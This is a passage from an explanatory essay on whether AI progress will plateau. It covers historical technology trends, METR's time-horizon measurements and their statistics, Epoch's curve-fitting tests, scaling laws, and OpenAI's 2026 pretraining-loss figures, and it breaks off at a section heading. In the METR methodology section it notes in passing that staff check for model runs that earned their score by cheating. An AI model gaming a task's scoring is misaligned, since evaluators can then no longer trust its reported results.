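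Alexander, who uses this example in Astral Codex Ten, thinks that the last type of engine reached its limit and that nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop a better one. The lack of demand was probably the more important cause, because much faster flight was physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached about 10,900 km/h in 2004 with a new type of jet engine called a scramjet. But few customers wanted faster flight. Only two supersonic airliners ever entered service, and both have been retired.

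### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. A decade later he revised this to every two years. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, studied the densest chips that Fairchild and Intel produced each year from 1959 to 2013. They found that density grew in six waves rather than as a smooth exponential. In each wave the number of transistors per square millimetre rose at least tenfold in about six years, then barely changed for at least three.

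Burg and Ausubel link most of the waves to new techniques. Engineers began by printing flat transistors onto silicon with light, later adopted silicon gates, and in the 1990s started using deep-ultraviolet lasers to draw finer patterns. *The real cost of sequencing* also describes decades-long exponential trends as a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each innovation.

A forecaster who fitted an S-curve during any of the lulls could have concluded far too early that Moore's law was ending. The number of waves is less certain, because Burg and Ausubel identified them in hindsight from one chip a year. A few product releases could therefore have produced some of the steps. They also found that miniaturisation had slowed considerably since 2000.

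Chipmakers had a huge market for better chips, and they used Moore's law to plan their research. According to Rock's law, the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. PollardsRho objects that each improvement in AI requires exponentially more resources. The same was true of chips, but their exponential trend lasted for decades because sales grew enough to cover the rising costs.

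### Solar and nuclear power

In the forecasts Alexander cites, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, but it soon rose again each time. Extrapolating the trend also failed. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar energy grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, while global energy use grew by about 2.6% a year. If both rates continued, solar would rise from about 0.2% of energy use to 20% by 2027. In the agency's optimistic scenario, solar panels would supply 16% of electricity in 2050.

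In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its total energy. It will probably pass the agency's projection of 16% long before 2050, but it will fall far short of Farmer and Lafond's figure of 20% of all energy in 2027. They presented that figure only as an extrapolation, and suspected that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does.

Solar power kept growing because cheaper panels attracted more buyers, and manufacturers found ways to cut costs as they produced more. But prices rose for several years in the 2000s, partly because materials became more expensive, before falling again.

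Nuclear power is about as old as solar power, but its cost rose while solar's fell. The first commercial plant opened in 1956, and over the following decades the cost of nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled, partly because making plants safer was expensive. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, expert forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. A 1980 extrapolation of the growth in nuclear output would also have been far too optimistic.

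### Self-driving cars

In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It did not, and several competitors, including General Motors' Cruise, later gave up. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who had led Tesla's work on self-driving AI, said the technology was still far from finished and remote staff were more involved than people might expect.

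Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in parts of some American cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, operates in 15 of them and gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before (Joshua Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In October 2026 it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The fleet is still small. Bloomberg estimates that more than 1,200 of the cars are in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in Denver (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

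California publishes more detailed figures, which Hubbard (2026) analyses in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than at its previous peak in April. In the third quarter its cars had six collisions per million miles, including minor contact, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. Remote staff helped about four times for every 100 rides, and the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

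Several things delayed general use even as the cars improved. A driverless car has to handle rare situations that a demonstration can avoid, and a mistake can kill someone. Regulators approve each new area separately, and every additional ride needs a physical car. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and rides in California fell that summer. The business is also expensive. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

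Musk predicted driverless taxis far too early, but people who concluded from the delays that they would never work were also wrong. Mistakes are easier to fix in most office work than in driving, because a person can correct a poor draft before it does harm. AI might therefore spread faster in offices, at least while people check its output. Replacing those people would require AI reliable enough to work unchecked, which is closer to the problem that delayed self-driving cars.

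### How AI compares

Like chip designers, AI developers have already moved from one technique to another, adding reinforcement learning and long reasoning to pretraining. A plateau in one method is therefore weak evidence of a plateau in AI as a whole. But chip designers had a clear aim, making transistors smaller, and each new technique served it. AI researchers have no single equivalent, because AGI may also require separate abilities such as lasting memory.

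Demand is more likely to sustain progress in AI than it was in fast aircraft. A model that can do more kinds of work has more potential customers, just as solar panels did when they became cheaper. Progress would slow if buyers found existing models good enough or investors stopped expecting to earn their money back. This could happen even if better AI remained possible, just as gains in airspeed slowed when faster aircraft were still possible. Whether companies can physically keep adding computing power is a separate question.

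People who expect a plateau can cite airspeed and nuclear power, while those who expect continued growth can cite chips and solar panels. Even a single example can support both sides. The airspeed record stopped rising in 1976 if we count only crewed jets, but not if we include the X-43A. Solar power did not level off as official forecasters expected, but it has also grown more slowly than the extrapolation that had it supplying a fifth of the world's energy by 2027. Using a large database makes it harder to pick examples that suit one side, although people are more likely to keep long records of technologies that succeed.

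These precedents are least informative about self-accelerating improvement, because aircraft and solar panels do not design their successors. Chips come closest, since engineers design them using computers built with older chips. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods. This feedback may have contributed, but so may growing investment.

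A trend can also pass an important threshold long before it ends. Chuck Yeager flew faster than sound in 1947, nearly three decades before the SR-71 set the airspeed record that still stands. AI progress could likewise produce AGI before it levels off.

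## Fitting curves to measures of AI capability

AI ability is harder to plot over time than the airspeed record because it has no unit that everybody accepts. Ordinary benchmark scores are a poor substitute, since once models answer every question correctly, their scores stay at 100% even if the models keep improving. Benchmarks don't help with long forecasts either. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* notes that nobody can predict test scores for the models of 2035, because nobody has yet written tests hard enough to challenge them.

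METR's solution was to measure models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in human working time. Its chart of these "time horizons" is some of the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially, and much of the dispute over curve fitting is about this chart.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. To estimate it, METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. The first version of the set had 170 tasks, and the second, introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), has 228.

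METR then pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It usually collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. METR has no valid human times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

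Next, the AI model attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run commands and read the results. Staff look for runs that earned their score by cheating. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures. If *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes, then

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = α − β log₂ *t*

A more capable model has a higher α, and β describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The 80% horizon on the same curve is much shorter. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two figures determine the whole curve, which gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

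Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that none of the earlier steps uses release dates. METR therefore found the exponential pattern in the data rather than building it into the method.

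The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people. AI agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. A model with that horizon has a chance of success that averages about even across two-hour tasks but varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

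### Doubling times from 2025 to 2026

If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*D*) each year. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025, or a factor of 3.3 a year. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a factor of 10 a year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
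| March 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 |

Part of the apparent speed-up comes from changes to the tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. It was shorter on the new tasks mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty. The 95% intervals for the two doubling times overlap considerably (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days).

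But growth had sped up on the old tasks too: the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period and 109 days for models since 2024. In August 2025, before METR changed the tasks, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. So the acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The November figure is about 110 days, which is longer than METR's January estimate for models since 2024.

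*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January release, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning was a sizable share of companies' spending on computing. In November, METR estimated that growth was still about tenfold a year. That counts somewhat against the prediction, although a recent slowdown would take time to show in a line fitted to several years of models.

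### Why an early logistic curve looks exponential

The usual objection to extending such a line is that it may be the start of a logistic curve. A logistic curve with ceiling *K* has the equation

*h*(*t*) = *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

It is steepest at time *t*₀, its inflection point, where it has reached half its ceiling. Long before then, it is almost identical to the exponential *E*(*t*) = *K*e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)). Dividing one by the other gives

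*h*/*E* = 1/(1 + *E*/*K*) = 1 − *h*/*K*

The logistic curve therefore falls below the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At one-twentieth of the ceiling it is 5% lower, and at the inflection point it is 50% lower.

Nobody could detect a 5% gap in METR's data. The January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Even a 50% gap would barely put a single model outside that interval, though several models in a row would make the gap clearer.

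The curve can also flatten soon after it looks exponential. Its growth rate is *r*(1 − *h*/*K*), so a doubling time that starts at 3.6 months has risen only to 3.8 months when *h* reaches one-twentieth of the ceiling. The curve reaches its inflection point 15 months later.

METR itself doesn't fit a logistic curve, because it has seen no evidence that growth is slowing and because small differences in early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Early data can't rule out a ceiling, but anyone who claims to have found one in such data needs unusually good evidence.

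### The logistic fit of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) claimed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the slowdown had already begun. Alexander lists their curve, the Wharton curve, among premature predictions of levelling off. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

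That comparison favours the logistic curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises errors in its logarithm. This also gives the newest models far more weight than the others. A 10% error in predicting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting a horizon of zero for the original GPT-4, whose horizon was 5.4 minutes, adds 29.

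The models released on either side of the inflection point, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. If the curve was at half its ceiling there, at about 100 minutes, the ceiling was about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

Later models easily passed this ceiling. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes in December 2025, but the 15 models in the fit did not include it. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two scales are not quite the same. But even if we raise the ceiling by 55%, the largest increase for any model that METR measured on both sets of tasks, it comes to just over five hours, which is still below the entire interval for Opus 4.6.

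Ge and colleagues had a second, more interesting model. They suggested that the recent gains came from two technologies, the base model that pretraining produces and the later training that teaches it to reason at length. In their equation

*h* = γ₁ × *b* × (1 + γ₂ × *r*)

*b* is the quality of the base model, *r* is the quality of its reasoning, and each follows its own logistic curve. In the fit, the inflection point for base models falls on 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the inflection point for reasoning falls on 6 June 2026.

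They multiply the two because reasoning improves a strong base model a great deal but is of little use to a weak one. They also prove that such a product grows like e^(*kt*) while all *k* technologies are young, that its growth slows as each technology matures, and that it stops growing when the last has matured. Each new technology would prolong the growth, much as new techniques did in the six waves that Burg and Ausubel found in chip density.

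The forecast of a plateau therefore depends on the assumption that no third technology will arrive. Ge and colleagues say so, and leave it to others to judge how likely another breakthrough is. They succeeded in their narrower stated aim of showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, since two very different curves fitted the same 15 models.

The two-part curve stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Its prediction was already too low in February. Doubling GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes every seven months gives less than four hours by the time of Opus 4.6, a third of METR's estimate and below the bottom of its interval. The predicted flattening is harder to judge because it would have begun only a few months before METR's November update, which reported rapid improvement.

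Refitting both curves with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point would probably make them fit well again. The failure of the forecasts rules out a ceiling of a few hours, but a ceiling of a few months is still possible.

### Epoch's test of eight curves

A curve with enough adjustable parameters will fit almost any past data, so a better test is whether it predicts data that it was not fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to eight kinds of curve and four measures of ability:

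- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch estimates from many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code

The simplest curve was a straight line. Two others allowed the slope to change, one at the best-fitting date and the other by giving reasoning models a separate line. The remaining five bent upwards at different rates. The most extreme was the hyperbola *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*), which becomes infinite at the date *t*₀.

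Epoch fitted each curve to the early models, used it to predict the later ones, then added one more observation and repeated this. It ranked the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months. More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. The main conclusions did not change.

Progress accelerated on ECI, time horizons and mathematics. On all three, fitting separate straight lines to the scores of reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line for all models gave the best forecasts.

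The exception has two plausible explanations. The first is that developers have not concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on the kind of work WeirdML tests, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The second is that Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would have been hard to detect. If the first explanation is right, the acceleration may be specific to the skills that developers train, and the other three measures would overstate how much progress has sped up overall, because they are weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that its result may not apply to other kinds of work.

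The study is good evidence that AI progress had not begun to slow by early 2026, but it provides no evidence about whether progress would slow later. Epoch didn't test a logistic curve, and six of the eight curves it did test could not show a slowdown whatever the data. The other two allowed a change of slope and so could have shown one, but on three measures the separate line for reasoning models was steeper.

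This result doesn't show self-accelerating improvement either. If AI's contribution to research made each advance come sooner, the slope should keep increasing, but the best fit was a single change from one steady rate to another. Several upward-bending curves forecast almost as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact shape. A one-time gain from a new training method would also produce two straight lines, without AI speeding up its own development. Reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer all arrived at about the same time, so we can't tell from the data which mattered most.

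### Long tasks and human times

All of these forecasts depend on measurements that become less reliable as models improve. The January 2026 version of METR's test had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, the test provides little evidence of how much longer a task it could handle, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 stretched to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended, including tests of judgement on which models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

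The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis without treating these times as exact. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

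If every human time is wrong by the same factor *c*, the doubling time doesn't change. Each horizon *h* becomes *ch*, and log(*ch*) = log *c* + log *h*, so the whole line moves up or down but keeps its slope. Only a factor that grows or shrinks with the length of the task would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one possible source of such an error: METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. They would have finished sooner than typical professionals, so the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and METR would have underestimated the growth in horizons.

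### Does a tenfold gain always mean the same thing?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length, *t*, makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with *f*(log₂ *t*), a flexible curve that they fitted to the data without letting it slope downwards. In a fuller version, they also estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed and failed it.

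Tasks got steadily harder as they got longer, except between about two and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rose. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the bend was real by dividing the tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Their curves were more accurate than the best version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same success curves.

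They also calculated an ability score for each model that isn't expressed in human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), so the steady rise on METR's chart is not an artefact of the flat stretch. But the vertical axis may measure a more general ability at these tasks, and its labels in minutes may be only approximately right.

The analysis matters most for tasks longer than a day, because nobody knows how quickly difficulty rises with length beyond that point. If a 1,000-hour task is barely harder for AI than a 100-hour one, a modest improvement could make horizons rise sharply, and people might mistake this for self-acceleration. If difficulty rises steeply instead, horizons could plateau even while models continue to improve.

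### Scales without fixed units

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the broader objection that no measure of AI ability has a constant unit like the degree Celsius. A one-point rise on a benchmark could be trivial at one level and enormous at another. Lewis argues that benchmarks can usually rank models correctly but can't show how much better one is than another, so claims that AI is accelerating or "hitting the wall" have no clear meaning.

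Suppose that five successive models each have four times the horizon of the last, and that all have the same β as GPT-5. METR's formula then gives their chances on a task that takes a person one hour:

| 50% time horizon | Doublings since the first model | Chance on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0 | 24% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 76% |
| 16 hours | 6 | 91% |
| 64 hours | 8 | 97% |

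If the models come out at regular intervals, the first column grows exponentially, the second rises in a straight line and the third levels off. Because all three columns describe the same models, someone can argue for acceleration, steady progress or a plateau by choosing the column that suits them.

Lewis's objection is strong against claims about general ability but weaker against forecasts of a particular measure. An employer who wants to know whether next year's model will complete a certain kind of one-day task can use the first or third column without knowing whether the gain was "really" large. Human time is also more meaningful than an arbitrary score, though METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that time horizons for real research work inside AI companies are far shorter than on METR's tasks.

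### What the curves say about the next year

Even a one-year forecast depends heavily on which reasonable straight line is used. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours. METR's three January doubling times imply that a leading model one year later would reach 19, 37 or 93 hours, depending on whether the line starts in 2019, 2023 or 2024.

Cotra, who now works at METR, made such a forecast in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and gave a central estimate of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that the horizon would be less than about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too low.

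Forecasters have also overestimated progress. A commenter replying to tdo noted that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* implied an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes that August. Opus 4.5, the leading model at the end of the year, could complete five-hour tasks only about half the time, so its 80% horizon was probably far below four hours.

The curves do give some evidence against a plateau in the next year. If horizons follow a logistic curve and will never double again, they must already have reached at least half their ceiling. Their growth rate would then have fallen by at least half, so their doubling time would have at least doubled. METR's estimates of the doubling time have instead become shorter. The best forecast for 2027 is therefore another large increase in the horizon, probably by a factor of three to ten. This reasoning doesn't cover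 an abrupt stop, such as from a shortage of money or electricity, because that can't be predicted from a smooth curve.

### Why the curves cannot give a date for AGI

Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025 that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, or about 170 working hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon, the longest that METR's January tasks could measure reliably, would need 3.4 more doublings to reach 170 hours. That would take about a year at the November rate and two years at the original rate.

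But a model that succeeds at half of all month-long software tasks is not AGI by any usual definition, and nobody has shown what time horizon would be enough. An employee needs to succeed far more than half the time, and many jobs depend on dealing with other people or on results that no program can score.

Other kinds of work may also be far behind. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the horizon for some kind of work is *k* times shorter than for software and both double every *D* months, that work lags software by *D* log₂ *k* months. For *k* = 1,000, the lag is three years if horizons double every 3.6 months and nearly six years if they double every seven months.

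Even this calculation assumes that every necessary ability is improving at the same rate. GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at storing new memories, although its time horizon on software tasks was about 60 times as long.

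## Rising inputs and diminishing returns

Graphs of AI ability over time don't show how much companies spent to achieve the gains. Developers have trained their largest models with several times more computing power each year, and PollardsRho objected that each gain in quality takes exponentially more resources than the last. Research on scaling laws has measured this relationship between resources and quality.

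### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each one predicted text it had not seen. Their measure was pretraining loss, a score for prediction error, so lower is better. Loss *L* fell smoothly as they increased compute *C*, the amount of calculation used in training:

*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05

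Here *C*₀ is a constant. Because the exponent is so small, ten times the compute reduces loss by only 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰).

That exponent is now mainly of historical interest. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their formula separates the two:

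*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A* and *B* are constants. *E* is the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. If a developer divides compute, *C*, between *N* and *D* in the best proportion, the rest of the loss falls roughly as *C*^(−0.15). Halving that part takes about 90 times as much compute, which is expensive but far less than a million times as much.

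Under both formulas, more compute always helps, but with diminishing returns. In the second, the possible gain shrinks as loss approaches *E*.

### What happens if inputs grow more slowly

If compute quadruples every year, loss falls by 6.7% every year under the 2020 exponent, even though each extra unit of compute reduces loss by less than the one before. If compute only doubles every year, loss falls by 3.4% a year, about half as fast.

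Better training methods also count as an input. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, which is equivalent to having 2.8 times as much compute each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in actual compute, this makes "effective compute" grow about 11-fold a year.

If companies then stopped adding compute, effective compute would still grow 2.8-fold a year, and progress on the logarithmic scale would continue at about 43% of its former pace. That is probably optimistic, because testing new methods also takes a lot of compute. Still, a shortage of chips or money alone would slow improvement, not stop it. For progress to plateau, researchers would also have to run out of better methods.

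### The claim that pretraining had reached its limit

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that new, larger models had disappointed their developers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had championed scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The following month he argued in a lecture that the supply of training text could not keep growing because there is only one internet.

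Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called such reports true in a narrow sense, because larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Clark said they were false in a larger sense, because companies had found something else to scale. OpenAI's o3 and similar models improved when they used more computation while answering a question.

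Outsiders couldn't check the narrow claim until 22 November 2026 because AI companies kept their loss figures secret. That day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure for setting safety limits.

### What the loss figures measure

OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in a text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gives one correct token a 50% chance and another a 10% chance, the two values are 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.50.

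A loss of *L* corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−*L*), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens. Dividing *L* by the natural logarithm of 2 gives the average number of bits needed to store each token if the model is used to compress the text.

| Log-perplexity | Mean probability of the correct token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
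| 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
| 0.732 | 48% | 1.06 |

The last row is the loss of an OpenAI model that was still unreleased in November 2026, according to *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. The small gaps between rows add up over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about three million times higher than a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

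Pachocki thinks most of what modern AI can do comes from training models to predict, or equivalently to compress, a vast body of data, and that other techniques mainly make use of the resulting intelligence. However, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity, a measure of prediction loss, is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident a model is.

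Suppose model A's first choice is right 90% of the time. It gives the correct token a 99% chance in those cases and 0.1% in the rest, for a loss of 0.70. Model B is right only 80% of the time, but it gives the correct token a 90% chance when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its loss is 0.33, so it scores much better despite making twice as many mistakes.

There is also no known way to convert a loss into a list of abilities. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Even with an accurate forecast of loss for 2028, we therefore could not infer whether a model with that loss could do most people's jobs.

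### OpenAI's flat stretch and steep fall

OpenAI published figures for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, and for the unreleased one. It tested them all on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. That ratio is uncertain, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR estimates from about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

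If a model gave the correct token a mean probability of 40%, that probability would rise by less than one percentage point in a year at the earlier rate and by almost seven at the later rate.

The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The main exception between them was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Loss fell steadily from GPT-5.3 onwards.

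So the reports of late 2024 were right that OpenAI's pretraining had stopped improving much, but wrong if they meant that it couldn't improve any further. GPT-4.5 is early evidence that it could, since it was a larger model and its loss fell. Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, says he argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was boring rather than plateauing. The 2026 figures support him, though the disagreement is understandable given the long flat stretch on the same chart.

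### How ability rose while loss barely changed

OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as measured by METR's time horizons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, in the middle of the flat stretch.

The most likely explanation is reinforcement learning and the long reasoning it teaches. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. A model that has learned to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again can solve far more problems without getting better at predicting the next word of someone else's code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the scaling-law researcher who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend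 on reinforcement learning. He reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ability while hardly changing loss.

The timing at different companies supports this account. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration in ECI was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed none until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company had therefore sped up once, rather than the industry's leading edge speeding up twice, to four times its original rate. The blogger suggests that Anthropic sped up when it, too, began large-scale training in reasoning. If so, the second acceleration can be explained without AI helping to build AI, although the Anthropic data are sparse.

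Reinforcement learning may have produced such fast gains partly because it started small. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, the company can increase it 100-fold while only about doubling total compute. Once it uses half, any further increase requires a similar increase in total compute. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* therefore argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning would be a one-time boost, moving the long-run trend forward by less than a year. The commenter thought reinforcement learning already used almost as much compute as pretraining in Grok 4, and possibly in GPT-5.

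But time horizons were still growing fast in November 2026, possibly because pretraining began improving again just as the easy gains from reinforcement learning were running out.

### Why the 2026 fall did not appear in capability scores

According to Techkoll, neither ECI nor METR's own capability index changed direction when OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast. If better prediction makes models more capable, the faster fall should also have shown up in tests of ability.

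On 5 December 2026, three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation in a research note, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Models also differ in how much they gain from writing out more reasoning before they answer. Both indices let models write a great deal, so progress in this skill raises scores even if loss stays the same. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly in their use of output during the flat stretch and mostly in prediction afterwards, which would have kept the total rising at a fairly steady rate.

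The explanation is plausible. If it is right, one component sped up while another slowed down, and the combined measures are the better guide to what models can do. This weakens the steep fall as evidence that AI as a whole is accelerating, although thezvi thinks the figures should make people more confident of an acceleration. The combined measures may lag behind, though, because developers have had only months to apply reinforcement learning to the improved base models.

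### Three explanations of the steep fall

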